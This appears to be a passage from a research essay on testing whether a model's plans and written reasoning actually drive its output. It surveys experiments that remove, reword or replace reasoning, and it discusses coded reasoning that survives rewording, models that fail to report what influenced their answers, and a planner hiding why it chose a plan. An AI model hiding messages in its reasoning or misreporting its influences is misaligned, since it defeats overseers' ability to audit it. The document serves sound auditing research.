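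A generator may be unable to follow an instruction it receives. BAGEL drew the specified number of objects 35% of the time when the number was in the plan and 43% when it was in the user's prompt, compared with 18% when neither mentioned it. BAGEL's failures to follow the plan therefore come mostly from its difficulty with counting, not from a weakness of plans. An auditor can run the same control for text by putting the plan's instruction directly in the prompt.

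A detail in a plan can change the output without improving its score. In tests by Xu and colleagues, stating a colour in the plan raised the chance of getting that colour by 45 to 58 percentage points. They conclude that their plans contain nothing beyond what a short identification of the subject supplies. This fits their scores for whether a picture shows the right subject, but it is too broad as a statement about influence.

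Text generators usually accept far more than 77 tokens, but a plan's influence may still fade as the text gets longer. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that the first chapter of generated books followed its plan best, with a score of 73.1%, and that later chapters followed theirs less and less. The system prepared the first chapter's plan differently, which may explain the drop after that chapter but not the continued decline. When Liu, Dehghan and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four coding models fixed more bugs. The auditor should therefore run the tests at several points in a long text.

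### Experiments with text

The coding models also show why agreement between a plan and the output is weak evidence that the plan influenced the output. Two of them, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, went through most of the original plan's phases even when given no plan, probably because they had learned this workflow in training. When the researchers told the models to edit the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway, so its behaviour had matched the original plan without depending on it.

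A higher score with a plan is also weak evidence that the plan influenced the content. In *LongEval* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a plan scored 73 overall, while the much stronger GPT-4o scored 61 without one. But GPT-4o scored higher on following the required content (82 to 71) and on avoiding repetition (82 to 72), and its overall score was lower only because its texts were too short.

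Most other experiments concern reasoning that a model writes before a short answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues removed, reworded or replaced this reasoning and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. The replacement was reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task. They expected these patterns:

| How the model uses its reasoning | Remove it | Reword it | Replace it |
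|---|---|---|---|
| It relies on the plain meaning | Answer less likely | Little change | Answer less likely |
| It relies on a code in the wording | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Answer less likely |
| It only needs the extra room to compute | Answer less likely | Little change | Little change |
| It knew the answer beforehand | Little change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to have each of the three faults. The expected test detected each fault, although the signal from rewording faded later in training on one task. These cases were easy because the model that was supposed to know the answer beforehand received it in the prompt, and the coded reasoning replaced numbers and key terms throughout. A code that depends on a single synonym would be much harder to detect.

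Their score also needs care. For rewording it is

(ln p_new − ln p_old) / −(ln p_new + ln p_old),

where p_old and p_new are the answer's probabilities before and after the edit. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 scores −0.33, but a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 scores −0.82, close to the minimum of −1. Measured in bits, the first fall is 1 bit and the second only 0.013. An auditor should report the difference in bits as well, so that a negligible change doesn't look serious.

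Replacing text can test something narrower than the auditor intends. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put errors into the last third of solutions to school maths problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the final line stating the answer, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that line. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that answer 63% to 100% of the time, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. If a plan contains a sentence that the generator can copy, the auditor should test the rest of the plan separately. Garcia also recommends testing the model on the question alone, since a model that can answer without the reasoning will appear unaffected by errors in it.

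*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's reasoning influences its answer by inserting a sentence into the reasoning. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, three models almost always included Einstein. The inserted sentence told them to leave him out and gave a reason. Across 50 questions of this type, the expected item appeared in over 99% of answers without the inserted sentence and in 7% to 44% with it.

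The experiment shows that written reasoning can control an answer, but it doesn't show that a model's ordinary reasoning includes everything that controls its answer. It also shows that asking a model what influenced its answer can't replace testing it. The models reported the inserted reason's influence in only 1% to 18% of cases when that reason was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was milder.

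Other experiments cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. In *Concise-9B* (2026), half of the answers were fixed within the first 36% of the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that up to 87% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the same pattern. Garcia found early answers in fewer than 5% of cases, perhaps because those models wrote short solutions without long stretches of checking. The later reasoning may still be useful, because a check that left the answer unchanged could have changed it if there had been a mistake.

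von Recum and colleagues swapped reasoning between models about 30% of the way through. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65% of problems from its own beginnings and 67% from those of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. QwQ solved 99% from its own beginnings and 97% from the smaller model's. Success depended mainly on which model finished the reasoning. The score covers only right and wrong answers, however, so the beginnings may have influenced other aspects of the text.

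### What passing all four tests would establish

Suppose a review generator passes every test. Adding a payment to the prompt doesn't change its reviews when the plan stays the same. Changing the plan changes the reviews as expected, rewording the plan has no effect, and removing it makes the reviews noticeably different. The auditor can then conclude that the plan influences the text in line with its plain meaning, and that, for prompts like those tested, payment has no large effect on the text except through the plan.

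This doesn't rule out a bypass for facts that nobody tested, such as the name of a competing restaurant. It also doesn't rule out rare effects. An effect that never appears in 300 independent trials could still occur up to 1% of the time, at 95% confidence, and much more often on prompts unlike those tested.

A plan can pass the rewording test and still contain a code that survives rewording. For example, a planner might mention the decorations before the staff in plans for paid reviews and after the staff in plans for unpaid ones, and a careful rewriter would probably keep that order. The auditor can check for codes in the order by shuffling the plan's items, but other patterns may remain.

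The tests also don't show why the planner chose its plan. If the owner is paying for the review, the planner might openly write "praise the wine", and the generator might do so. This system could pass all four tests. A reader of the plan could tell that the review would praise the wine, but not that the owner had paid for the praise. To find that out, the auditor has to change the payment in the prompt and compare the resulting plans.
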